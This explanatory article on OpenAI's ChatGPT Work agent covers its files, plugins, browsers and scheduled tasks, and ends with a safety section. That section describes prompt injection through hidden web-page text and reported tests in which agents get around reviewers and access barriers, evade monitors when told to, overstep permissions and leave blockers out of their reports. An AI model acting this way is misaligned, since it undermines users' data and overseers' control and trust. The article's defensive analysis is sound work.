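A Project is probably the manager's best choice. She can write the point about the licence into its instructions, and every new task in the Project will receive them. Otherwise the October report depends on whether the agent searches her old conversations and whether Personal Context returns the right excerpt.

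Shlok compares this with OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on a dedicated computer, where it keeps notes and files that later tasks can load directly. OpenAI's agent has much less control over what it remembers. He guesses that OpenAI wanted to reuse systems that already served ChatGPT's users, that letting one agent access every file and conversation would be unsafe, and that separate services leave OpenAI in charge of sharing, syncing and file versions. The first guess is easy to believe because OpenAI assembled the product largely from existing parts.

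The Library has changed somewhat since his tests. In August, Work saved a file it had made if the user asked or if the agent judged the file worth keeping. By late November, according to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically saved eligible files that users uploaded or created in a chat. The storage limit was 20 GB for Plus and Business and 100 GB for Pro. On eligible Plus and Pro accounts, a feature called Space had replaced the Library page, though the saved files were still available there.

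Keeping copies in several places makes information harder to remove. If the manager's spreadsheet contained individual salaries, deleting the conversation would not delete the copy in her Library and might not delete a saved memory. OpenAI tells users who want to remove remembered information to clear it from every place it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats and connected apps.

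### When a task reads an old file

A report can also be wrong because the task used an outdated copy of a file. Shlok found that an uploaded file exists both in the task's working directory and in the Library, and that the two copies do not synchronise. If a second task changes the Library copy and the user then resumes the first task, the first task still reads its old copy.

Suppose the accounts department discovers that it counted a $4,000 contractor invoice twice. The manager opens a new task and asks the agent to correct the spreadsheet in her Library. Contractors now cost $80,000, total spending is $432,000, and the department is 8% over budget. The next day she goes back to the original task and asks for a slide summarising the report. The agent reads its own copy of the spreadsheet, which still counts the invoice twice, and makes a slide showing total spending of $436,000, or 9% over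 budget.

This error is hard to catch because the agent has correctly used the numbers it was given. If she asks where the figure came from, the agent can point to a spreadsheet cell that matches the slide, so she has to notice that the file itself is out of date. The safest course is to attach the corrected version to the original task, or to tell the agent to fetch it from the Library before doing anything else.

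### Work Cloud and Work Local

So far the manager has been using Work Cloud. In the desktop app, she could instead choose Work Local, which runs on her own computer. She would open the folder containing the budget, and the agent could work on the spreadsheet there. With her permission, it could also use other programs on the computer.

Local mode would save her from uploading a second copy of the spreadsheet, but a bad edit could damage the original. When Shlok tested Work, users also couldn't move a local task to the cloud. Work Cloud is the better fit for a report she wants to check from her phone on the way to a meeting.

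In local mode, the agent acts on the user's computer, but data can still leave it. OpenAI warns that messages and task context may be stored in the cloud even when the work runs locally. In the Codex design that Bolin describes, the harness on the user's machine sends the prompt and the output of each tool to a model elsewhere. OpenAI's own models run on its servers, so figures that the agent reads from a local spreadsheet leave the computer. Local mode may therefore not meet a company's confidentiality needs.

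Administrators can turn the two forms on separately. An employee who has only Work Local can use the agent in the desktop app but cannot start a cloud task.

### Why people found it confusing

At launch, the two forms had the same name but did different tasks. On 10 July, the day after the release, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of the difference and said it failed to clarify the product.

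Two days later, the technology analyst Benedict Evans was harsher, calling the app "incredibly chaotic, confused and messy" and "really bad work" (Evans, 2026). He suggested, without offering evidence, that turnover among OpenAI's managers might be partly to blame, since Fidji Simo, who had led its product business, was stepping down after a medical leave. The confusion itself was clear enough from OpenAI's own description of how the app worked.

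OpenAI fixed the most obvious problem within a week. Cloud tasks synced across the web, phones and the desktop app from 16 July, while local tasks stayed on the user's computer, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). OpenAI also made the desktop menus clearer by having users choose first between ChatGPT and Codex, and then between Chat and Work within ChatGPT. Chat and Work conversations appeared in one list, and users' existing Projects became available in the app.

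On 30 August Willison still called Work "an extraordinarily confusing and very powerful product." By then he was more concerned with when to use Work instead of Chat. OpenAI advised using Chat for an answer, an explanation or a short draft, and Work for a task with a clear outcome, such as an analysis or a slide deck. Willison found this "almost entirely useless" because he had been using Chat for all those things for years. He thought it more helpful to list what only Work could do, such as run code with open access to the internet or keep files from one session to the next.

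His list is more useful to someone who knows what those features are for. The manager with a budget to explain would probably find OpenAI's rule more helpful, at least for a report that draws on several sources. The rule helps least with smaller jobs, such as turning one spreadsheet into a chart, which either mode might handle.

OpenAI may eventually stop making users choose between Chat and Work. Shlok reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had confirmed that the two would merge by the end of 2026. In early December, OpenAI was still telling users to pick one at the start of a conversation. A merger would not by itself determine whether a task runs in the cloud or on the user's computer.

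## How does it use other apps and websites, and work while the user is away?

ChatGPT Work can reach outside information by calling a service through a plugin, opening a website in a browser, or operating programs on the user's own computer. In the September budget example, the agent had to fetch Slack messages that weren't on its cloud computer to learn that two contractors had stayed on because a product launch slipped. It can also do these things on a schedule, while the user is away. OpenAI has changed most of these features since July, sometimes within weeks.

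### What a plugin contains

Users install plugins from a directory inside ChatGPT. A plugin can include apps, which connect the agent to services such as Slack or Salesforce, and skills, which teach it a way of working. It can also include app templates, which are connections that a company's administrator has to configure before staff can use them. On 29 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), plugins gained interactive panels and file editors that open alongside the conversation.

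Some plugins contain only skills and don't connect to anything, while the Sales plugin had 20 skills and could use 29 apps when Shlok examined it in August. Some of Work's basic abilities, including making spreadsheets and publishing websites, also come as plugins.

OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* uses a meeting to explain how plugins differ from skills. The Gmail and Google Calendar plugins let the agent find the latest email about a project and suggest a time for a first meeting. A skill called meeting-prep saves the user's preferred briefing format for the next meeting.

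After installing a plugin, the user normally has to sign in to the service and review the permissions before ChatGPT can use their account. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* notes, however, that some apps need no individual sign-in or use a connection that an administrator manages. On 28 August OpenAI began letting paying users connect several accounts, such as a personal and a work calendar, to the Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts plugins. It extended this to other plugins on 17 September.

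OpenAI launched an earlier kind of plugin in March 2023, but its co-founder Greg Brockman recently admitted that those "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready," the technology site The Decoder reported. OpenAI then introduced custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT that users began building in late 2023, followed by connectors and apps. In July it repackaged existing apps as plugins, and in September it announced plans to retire custom GPTs. Outside developers have some reason to wonder how long the current format will last.

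### How a request reaches Slack and comes back

Most of these apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard published by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The main part of such an app is an MCP server, a program that connects the agent's harness to a service and offers a set of tools. Each tool does one thing, such as searching messages or sending an email.

Suppose the manager has connected her Slack account. The search for "contractor" would go roughly like this:

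1. The harness gets a list of tools from the Slack app's MCP server. Each entry has a name, a description and the inputs the tool needs, and the harness makes these available to the model.
2. The model requests the search tool and fills in the inputs: the word "contractor", her team's channel and the dates to cover.
3. The harness sends the request to the server in MCP's standard format. The connection she approved earlier lets the server act for her account.
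4. The server runs the search in Slack and collects the matching messages.
5. The server returns the messages to the harness, which adds them to the prompt. The model can now read that two contractors stayed on.

Every MCP server uses the same format, so OpenAI does not need a new kind of harness for each service, and a company can write one server that works with several agents.

The agent can read only what the connected account has access to. If a colleague had explained the contractor costs in a private channel that the manager couldn't read, the search would return nothing, just as it would if nobody had discussed them. A line in the report such as "no explanation found" would therefore be weak evidence that none existed.

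### Plugins that the agent does not suggest

The directory already held more than 1,000 plugins when Shlok wrote about it, about three weeks after launch. OpenAI had said in its launch announcement that ChatGPT could suggest relevant ones during a conversation. Shlok found that Work used installed plugins smoothly but never suggested one he hadn't installed. When he asked it to look for flights and hotels, it searched the web, although several travel plugins were available. It did not suggest Expedia's plugin even when he named Expedia.

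A plugin can do things that a web search can't. Shlok pointed out that a travel plugin might have returned better results, used fewer tokens and let him book directly.

On 21 August OpenAI changed its plugin rankings on the web and phones to favour plugins that people kept using after installing them. Better rankings help people browsing the directory but don't ensure that the agent offers a plugin at the right moment. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, as updated in late October, again mentions plugin suggestions during conversations. Shlok's test predates both changes, so the agent may do better now. For an unfamiliar kind of job, it is still worth checking the directory first, then naming the plugin in the request with an @ sign.

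### The cloud browser

For the many websites that have no plugin, Work has a cloud browser, a copy of Chrome that runs separately from the computer where the agent keeps its files. The agent controls the browser through tool calls, which let it read a page, click, type, scroll, take screenshots and move files between the browser and its own computer. It can also run code on a page. When Willison asked for the headings on his website, the agent wrote a few lines of JavaScript that collected them.

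At launch, the cloud browser was only for public pages. The mid-July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said a task would stop if a site required a sign-in or payment. But a few weeks later, Shlok reported signing in to Google in one task and still being signed in when he started another. He also described taking over the live browser to enter a password, which may be how he signed in to Google. OpenAI was probably updating the product faster than its help pages.

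OpenAI announced support for signed-in websites on 25 August, initially for Plus and Pro subscribers. According to the October version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses when it reaches a supported sign-in page, and another model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the web address and then enter a username and password in a secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser. The agent's model cannot see these credentials, and ChatGPT does not store them.

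The browser stores the session in cookies, so later tasks can use the account until the session expires or the user clears it. The secure form protects the password, but the agent can still act inside the account. OpenAI designed the agent to ask for confirmation before steps such as a booking or payment.

The sign-in feature worked unevenly at first. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that, the day after its release, the reviewer could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites blocked the login, and at other times the controls froze or no login panel appeared. On an iPhone, a site with a simple password form worked immediately. Apple's affiliate dashboard showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, so the reviewer took over, solved several challenges and handed control back to the agent, which then retrieved and analysed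 the data. After signing in on the phone, the reviewer could use both sites' accounts from the Mac too.

Shlok had found that users couldn't take over the browser on a phone, but that limit was gone by the time MacStories tested the agent. OpenAI's October instructions cover both phones and computers. The agent asks the user to take over if it gets stuck, and the user can ask for a link to the live browser at any time.

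Some websites reject the cloud browser whatever the user does. In Shlok's tests, Amazon's American site blocked the browser as an unsupported "session or client". The agent also failed to copy a shared album from Google Photos, because the site kept timing out. Both tasks worked when he ran them on his own computer. He attributed the difference to the cloud browser running in a data centre.

OpenAI lets each website decide whether to admit the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a site's operator can verify that they come from ChatGPT. This makes the agent easier to admit, and presumably also easier to block.

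### Browsers and programs on the user's own computer

The desktop app adds a built-in browser, a connection to the user's regular Chrome browser, and computer use, which lets the agent operate ordinary programs through the screen. These three tools differ mainly in which accounts and files the agent can reach.

| Method | Where it runs | Accounts it can use | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin with a connected app | Usually through an online service | Those the user has connected | Finding messages, reading documents, updating a calendar |
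| Cloud browser | OpenAI's servers | Those the user has signed in to there | Web tasks that should continue after the user leaves |
| Built-in browser | The desktop app | Those the user has signed in to there | Research and pages the user wants to follow or mark up |
| Chrome extension | The user's own Chrome | Those already open in Chrome | Internal dashboards and forms behind an existing login |
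| Computer use | The user's desktop | Whatever the permitted programs can reach | Programs with no suitable plugin or website |

The built-in browser keeps its own cookies and logins and doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The user can select part of a page in it and leave a comment for the agent, which is useful when they are designing a website together. If the manager is already signed in to a company dashboard in Chrome, the Chrome extension saves her from logging in again. On 31 August OpenAI made the extension available for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

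As an example of computer use, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes finding the over-budget categories in Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet program. On a Mac, the user must first let ChatGPT record the screen and control other programs. The Linux preview of the desktop app, which OpenAI released on 14 August, let the agent use a browser but not other desktop programs.

OpenAI recommends a connected app or plugin over the cloud browser when either would work. It also makes sense to prefer them over computer use, because a plugin can request one particular message, while an agent working through the screen has to find the right window and click the right button. The manager would use the Slack plugin for her team's messages and the cloud browser for a supplier's website that has no plugin. She would choose computer use for an old accounting program that is only on her laptop.

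Since 31 August, the built-in browser has supported WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a web page offer its own tools to the agent. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes how the agent can use them to find information and update content without relying only on clicks and typing. Only some websites provide these tools, and they don't work through the Chrome extension.

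### Scheduled tasks

A scheduled task tells the agent to do something later without another request. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that:

- run once, such as a reminder next Friday
- recur, such as a summary every weekday morning
- monitor something and notify the user when it changes, such as the status of a delivery
- start when an event occurs in a connected app, such as the arrival of an email.

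Monitoring and event-triggered tasks can look alike to the user, but a monitoring task has to keep checking, while an event-triggered task can wait for a webhook, an automatic message that one service sends another when something happens. OpenAI advertised event-triggered tasks at launch but introduced webhooks only on 25 August, for new Gmail messages, new Slack channel messages and activity on GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). On 29 September it let other plugins supply events through MCP, although developers have to build support for this into each plugin.

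An event-triggered task has a trigger, a condition and a prompt. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a journalist let ChatGPT watch all incoming Gmail but told it to interrupt only when a message created an obligation. Gmail triggers can filter by sender or subject but not by whether a message creates an obligation, so the model has to read each message and judge whether to interrupt the user.

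In late November 2026 OpenAI allowed 3 active scheduled tasks on Free and Go, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. Free users could run a recurring task at most once a day, while paid plans generally allowed hourly runs. Event-triggered tasks required Plus or a higher plan, and all of a user's event-triggered tasks together could run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. OpenAI may group several events into one run, so a Slack channel with more than 30 messages an hour may not exceed the limit.

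OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* advises users to run a job once in an ordinary conversation and correct the result before scheduling it. Its example task uses Gmail and Google Calendar to prepare briefs for the day's meetings every weekday at 9 a.m., and includes an instruction not to send messages or change events.

Asking the agent to draft a message instead of sending it also makes the task less likely to pause while the user is away. A task that tries to send a message or change outside data may need approval, and it then waits until the user responds. Someone who schedules an overnight report and asks the agent to email it to the team may wake up to an approval request instead of a sent email.

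### Starting afresh or resuming a conversation

Some scheduled tasks open a new conversation for every run and start from a saved prompt. Others continue an existing conversation with its earlier messages intact. OpenAI calls the signal that resumes such a conversation a "heartbeat".

Starting fresh each month suits the manager's report, because the figures are new and the old working material would mostly get in the way. But the saved prompt then has to contain or point to everything important, including her rule about the software licence. Storing the budget in a Project wouldn't be enough, because as of late November a scheduled task created in a Project couldn't read the files stored there. She could instead keep the spreadsheet in Google Drive, connect the Drive plugin and put the licence rule in the task's instructions.

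Resuming the original conversation is better for an unfinished job. If the manager is waiting for the accounts department to correct an invoice, that conversation already contains the report, the disputed amount and her reason for waiting. OpenAI's *Automations*, written for Codex before ChatGPT Work came out, recommends specifying what such a task should do each time it resumes, what is worth reporting and when to stop. In August, Shlok could use heartbeats in the desktop app but not in Work on the web.

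### When the computer has to stay on

The user's computer must be on, with the desktop app open, for any task that involves local files, computer use, a browser on the user's desktop, or a skill saved only on that machine. Some plugins also depend on programs on the user's computer, and OpenAI labels plugins that cannot run on the web "Desktop only".

If the manager schedules a morning brief that uses a spreadsheet on her laptop, she can move the file to a connected online drive so the task can run while the laptop is off.

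The user still has to decide that a job needs doing. Shlok saw some progress on this when Work found a call in his calendar and offered a ready-made request for a briefing. It used his calendar, his email and what ChatGPT remembered about his interests, but did nothing more until he sent the request.

On 29 September, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that pursue a goal between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and its user defines what it may do on its own. OpenAI initially offered dots to eligible Pro and Business Premium users.

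### From an analysis to a website

With Sites, the user can publish the analysis as a web page instead of a finished report and update it as the figures change. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, the user asks for a website and supplies the content, the agent builds a private preview, and the user requests changes. Deploying the Site gives it a web address. It remains private until the owner changes who can see it, although workspace administrators may also have access.

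Willison tested this in August by asking Work, in a single request, to find every London example of the "pelican in her piety", a medieval Christian image of a pelican feeding her young with her own blood, and to make a website about them. It produced a catalogue of 28 locations with photographs, an explanation of its method and a downloadable data file. Willison found that a Site can also run programs on a server and store information. For example, the manager could publish a budget dashboard where each department adds comments to its own figures.

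Sites were harder to keep up to date at first. *ChatGPT sites*, an early, undated OpenAI page, said that Sites could not connect directly to live data and recommended a separate automation to gather updates. On 29 September, OpenAI let owners attach recurring cloud schedules to a Site. By late October, Sites in supported company workspaces could also use each visitor's connected apps. A dashboard of assigned work can then show each employee a different list, depending on what they are allowed to see in the underlying app.

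Scheduled updates run in the background and cannot use the access that a visitor approved while using the Site, so the owner has to give them another way to reach the data. Visitors' permissions also don't protect figures that the agent has copied into the page itself. If the manager publishes a table of individual salaries, everyone who can open that page can read it.

At launch, Business and Enterprise customers already had Sites, and OpenAI began extending the beta to Pro and Edu users, with Plus due to follow. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not publish Sites publicly. On 3 September, OpenAI allowed eligible owners to share a Site with named people outside their company without making it public. On 15 October, it removed the fixed limit on the number of Sites for Plus and Pro users. In late October, each Site's database was still limited to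 10 GB.

Colleagues can edit a Site together, but the owner should choose them carefully. An editor can inspect the live database and, once the owner has published the Site for the first time, release new versions without asking the owner. A bad change may also be hard to undo, because restoring an earlier version brings back the Site's code but not its database or uploaded files. If an update damages the manager's stored budget figures, restoring last week's version will not repair them.

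## What can go wrong, and what safeguards are there?

ChatGPT Work can do damage if a stranger tricks it or if it makes a mistake on its own. Some safeguards help with both. For example, an agent that asks before sending an email gives the user a chance to notice a theft or a wrong attachment.

### How a web page can mislead the agent

Suppose the manager from the budget example asks ChatGPT Work to compare three suppliers of accounting software. One supplier has hidden an instruction on its web page, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading the page to rank its product first. The manager can't see the instruction, but the agent can read it. If the agent follows it, the manager's report will recommend that supplier without giving the real reason.

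This is prompt injection. The manager's request and the supplier's page reach the model as text in the same prompt. The request carries more weight, but the model still has to recognise that a sentence on the page is not an order to obey. Willison, one of the people who coined the term in 2022, doubts that a warning in the prompt is enough. Models don't respond the same way every time, and an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways.

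### The lethal trifecta

A slanted recommendation might lead the manager to buy the wrong software. An attacker could use the same trick to steal her budget if the agent had a way to send it.

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison pointed out in August that ChatGPT Work has all three. It can read the user's email and files, it reads web pages and incoming messages, which anyone can write, and it can send data out through the browser, connected apps and the programs it runs.

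Code that the agent runs gives attackers a bigger opening in Work Cloud than in ordinary Chat, where such code cannot reach websites. Willison found that Work Cloud appeared to let code contact any site by default, although a setting can restrict it to a list. The comparable environment in Anthropic's Claude allowed little more than downloading software packages and copying code from GitHub. Willison called internet access the most exciting feature of Work Cloud because the agent could download and use almost any tool, but an attacker could use the same connection to collect stolen files.

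Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up, since an office agent is not much use without private data or outside material. He also wrote in 2025 that stopping 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

In August he complained that OpenAI had not explained how it protected Work against prompt injection. He guessed that it relied on auto-review, in which another model checks important actions before the agent takes them.

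This was a little harsh on OpenAI, which had mentioned auto-review in its launch announcement and, on 15 July, described how it trained GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks. But neither post explained what would stop a program on the agent's cloud computer from sending a file to an unfamiliar website. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Willison directly. In September it described more of Work's safeguards, including approval rules, automated review and a new monitoring system, but did not explain how they apply to each way data could leave.

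OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to personal and smaller business accounts in June, restricts outgoing network requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker. It does not stop hidden instructions from reaching the model or distorting an answer. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the mode was for people at higher risk and "not meant for everyone", because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison liked the design but concluded from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined attacker. That seems a fair inference, since OpenAI would otherwise have little reason to offer the mode.

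### Connected apps and files

Suppose the hidden text on the supplier's page is an instruction to send the September budget rather than write a good review. The agent can send the budget only if it has access to it, so the first safeguard is choosing which apps and files to connect. If the manager hasn't connected her Google Drive, the agent can't take a spreadsheet from it, however persuasive the hidden text is. This limit is dependable because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

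It cannot protect material that the agent needs for the job, such as the budget when the manager wants a budget report. The agent may also have access to more than she remembers, because tasks in Work Cloud appear to share storage and old spreadsheets may still be there. A supplier comparison doesn't need her email or files, so she could leave both disconnected for that job.

OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* describes the limits companies can set on ChatGPT's use of SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files. ChatGPT can reach only what the employee's own account can open, and an administrator can narrow that further to chosen SharePoint sites and exclude files with certain confidentiality labels. Actions such as uploading files or managing sharing links stay off until the administrator enables them, even if Microsoft's permissions already allow them.

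OpenAI enforces the list of approved SharePoint sites, but the Microsoft permissions for live search cover every file the employee can read. The narrower limit therefore depends on OpenAI's software working correctly. A company with a few extremely sensitive files might prefer to keep them out of the employee's account.

### Websites and network access

A list of approved domains can stop the agent from sending a company's budget to an unfamiliar website. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a September announcement for business customers, introduced controls that let companies restrict the agent to approved websites and desktop programs, and manage its uploads, downloads and browsing history.

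Approved sites can still be a source of attacks because many of them publish text from strangers, such as a product review or shared document that might contain hidden instructions. A trusted file-sharing service could also accept an upload to an attacker's account. A limit on web traffic would not necessarily stop the agent from sending an email through a connected Gmail account.

### The user's approval

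If the agent can reach both the budget and an outside address, the manager may get a chance to refuse before it sends the budget there. OpenAI gives the model a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to pause for approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. On the web and phones, she has to respond with the buttons on the screen. A spoken "yes" during a voice conversation does not count, according to OpenAI.

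The policy works only if the model recognises when it should ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the launch models, reports Sol's scores in tests of computer use, where 1.00 is perfect. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions that needed confirmation. If the scores are the share of cases it handled correctly, Sol failed in about one in 14 cases in that last group.

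The person may also approve something harmful. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers using its coding agent, according to Willison. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused.

Anthropic published the result to support its own automatic alternative to approval prompts, and paid participants may care less about damage than people using their own files. But the participants were developers, who should recognise a dangerous command better than most office workers. Willison blames confirmation fatigue, the habit of clicking "OK" after many harmless requests. The manager might miss a request to email her budget to a stranger if it were the fortieth prompt that day, though she would probably notice it if it were the only one.

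### Auto-review

Auto-review uses a model to check actions, so it doesn't depend on a person who may tire of approval prompts. In Codex, a second model examines certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, the walled-off area where the agent normally works. If it judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI uses its most advanced models to review important actions involving connected tools, partly to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. This review should catch, for example, an attempt to send a budget to an unknown address.

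A harmful action that looks routine is harder to catch. If the agent sends the budget to the company's real accountants but attaches the version with individual salaries, the reviewer may not detect a problem. Willison gave the example of a malicious software package that steals data during what looks like an ordinary installation step. He did not see how any automatic reviewer could reliably stop that.

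Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's reviewing model is called auto mode. In Anthropic's study, it would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the developers refused. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. OpenAI's reviewer may do better or worse.

OpenAI tested whether the agent accepts a refusal and published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the more capable model it added to Work in September. Each test began just after auto-review had blocked an action in a simulated office task. The agent could stop or look for a safer method, but it failed if it retried something similar or tried to get around the reviewer.

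At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of the time. It mostly retried similar commands, but in 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts.

Astra complied less reliably when the barrier came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error. It looked for a way around the restriction in 19% of tests, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without other safeguards that might have stopped the agent. Still, the results suggest that a company should not rely on an error message to keep an agent out of a folder.

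OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now also monitors all of Astra's work with tools that look for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. It also reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers tell it to, and that it is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide what it was doing, so they are better evidence that Astra can hide its actions than that it tends to.

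### How often do the attacks work?

For the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI tested its models against prompt injection by hiding known attacks in tool results and checking whether the models followed them. It reported that Sol and Terra resisted all the attacks that came through connected apps, and Luna resisted 99.9%. The models resisted fewer of the stronger attacks that came through search and other tool calls, with Sol resisting 91.0%, Terra 94.6% and Luna 89.7%.

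Testing a model only against known attacks is limited because a real attacker can invent new ones. OpenAI therefore built a model called GPT-Red to attack other models (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for making another model misbehave, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did.

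OpenAI tested GPT-Red against the older GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked a Codex agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, in ten scenarios where the aim was to leak data, and succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when given the same task. The Codex harness alone was evidently not enough to protect a weak model.

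OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and, on 3 August, added new test results to the system card. In the indirect tests, the attacker could place one message in outside content to try to make the agent do something beyond the user's request. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol is the most capable of the three but was slightly more vulnerable than the others. Attacks that came directly from the user in chat succeeded against Sol only 0.05% of the time.

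Astra did much better in September. The table shows how often attacks worked, so lower figures are better.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One indirect attack by GPT-Red | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| At least one success in 15 attempts, Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, supplied the second test. The test used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that were coding, using tools or operating a computer. The attacks were meant to make the agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make an unauthorised payment.

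The second row is higher partly because the attacker gets more tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, that chance is about 3% for 15 attempts and 19% for 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist a close copy, but the calculation shows why a small failure rate doesn't impress Willison.

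The Gray Swan result is also more informative about unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested them with GPT-Red, though in scenarios it had kept out of training. A model might learn to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than attacks in general. Astra improved in both tests, which suggests that it learned at least some general resistance.

None of these figures measures a particular user's chance of having data stolen. The test attacks are deliberately strong, and most web pages contain no attack. The GPT-Red tests measure the model's own resistance, but approvals and auto-review may also protect a Work user.

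OpenAI's documents also cover different products, which matters when comparing them. In August, OpenAI published good results for an updated Sol, but it put that version in Chat and kept Work on the July version.

### Wrong edits and deleted files

The agent can lose or expose data without any attacker. OpenAI tests one common accident, overwriting somebody else's work, by placing a user's changes among the files and then giving the model a difficult task. OpenAI reported these results for the models available at launch:

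| Model | Preserved the user's changes | Preserved them and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 0.88 | 0.44 |

OpenAI described Sol as still strong at this, but it did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.5. Earlier models received extra instructions to be cautious, while OpenAI tried to train caution into GPT-5.6 so that it could work more independently. The tests are harder than ordinary office work, but a score of 0.83 is a good reason to give the agent a copy of an important spreadsheet and keep the original elsewhere.

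OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had requested, though this was still rare. Astra did better in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, drawing about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automations broader permissions than they needed.

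In the test most relevant to office work, the models used simulated email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales programs. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately confusing, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often the models caused certain harmful outcomes, with and without the default confirmation policy.

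| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

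The confirmation policy helped Sol a lot, especially with payments. It helped Astra much less, because Astra already avoided most of the errors. It did not reduce the rate at which Astra sent data to the wrong place, perhaps because the model didn't recognise that those cases needed confirmation.

In its September announcement for businesses, OpenAI said Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol on an internal benchmark. That comparison left out the extra confirmation and automated review. With the default policy in the system card's test, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, a reduction of about 63%, which is probably a better guide to what a customer would notice.

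### Reports that leave out a problem

Suppose the manager asks for the October report, but the October spreadsheet is missing from the folder. The agent should tell her. If it estimates the figures from September and delivers a neat document without mentioning the gap, she may send the report to her director. This error is harder to notice than a deleted file because the report looks complete.

GPT-6 Astra had improved in this kind of honesty. When OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a search tool and made the tool unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem unacknowledged. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims, such as reporting a check the model never ran, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

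OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

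OpenAI responded by adding instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions but do not eliminate them. It described this fix for Codex, so people using the same models in Work may not get the full benefit. OpenAI's products already included standard instructions against misleading reports when it tested GPT-6 Astra, but it left those instructions out of its deception tests to measure the model alone. Users of Work may therefore see fewer omissions than the tests suggest.

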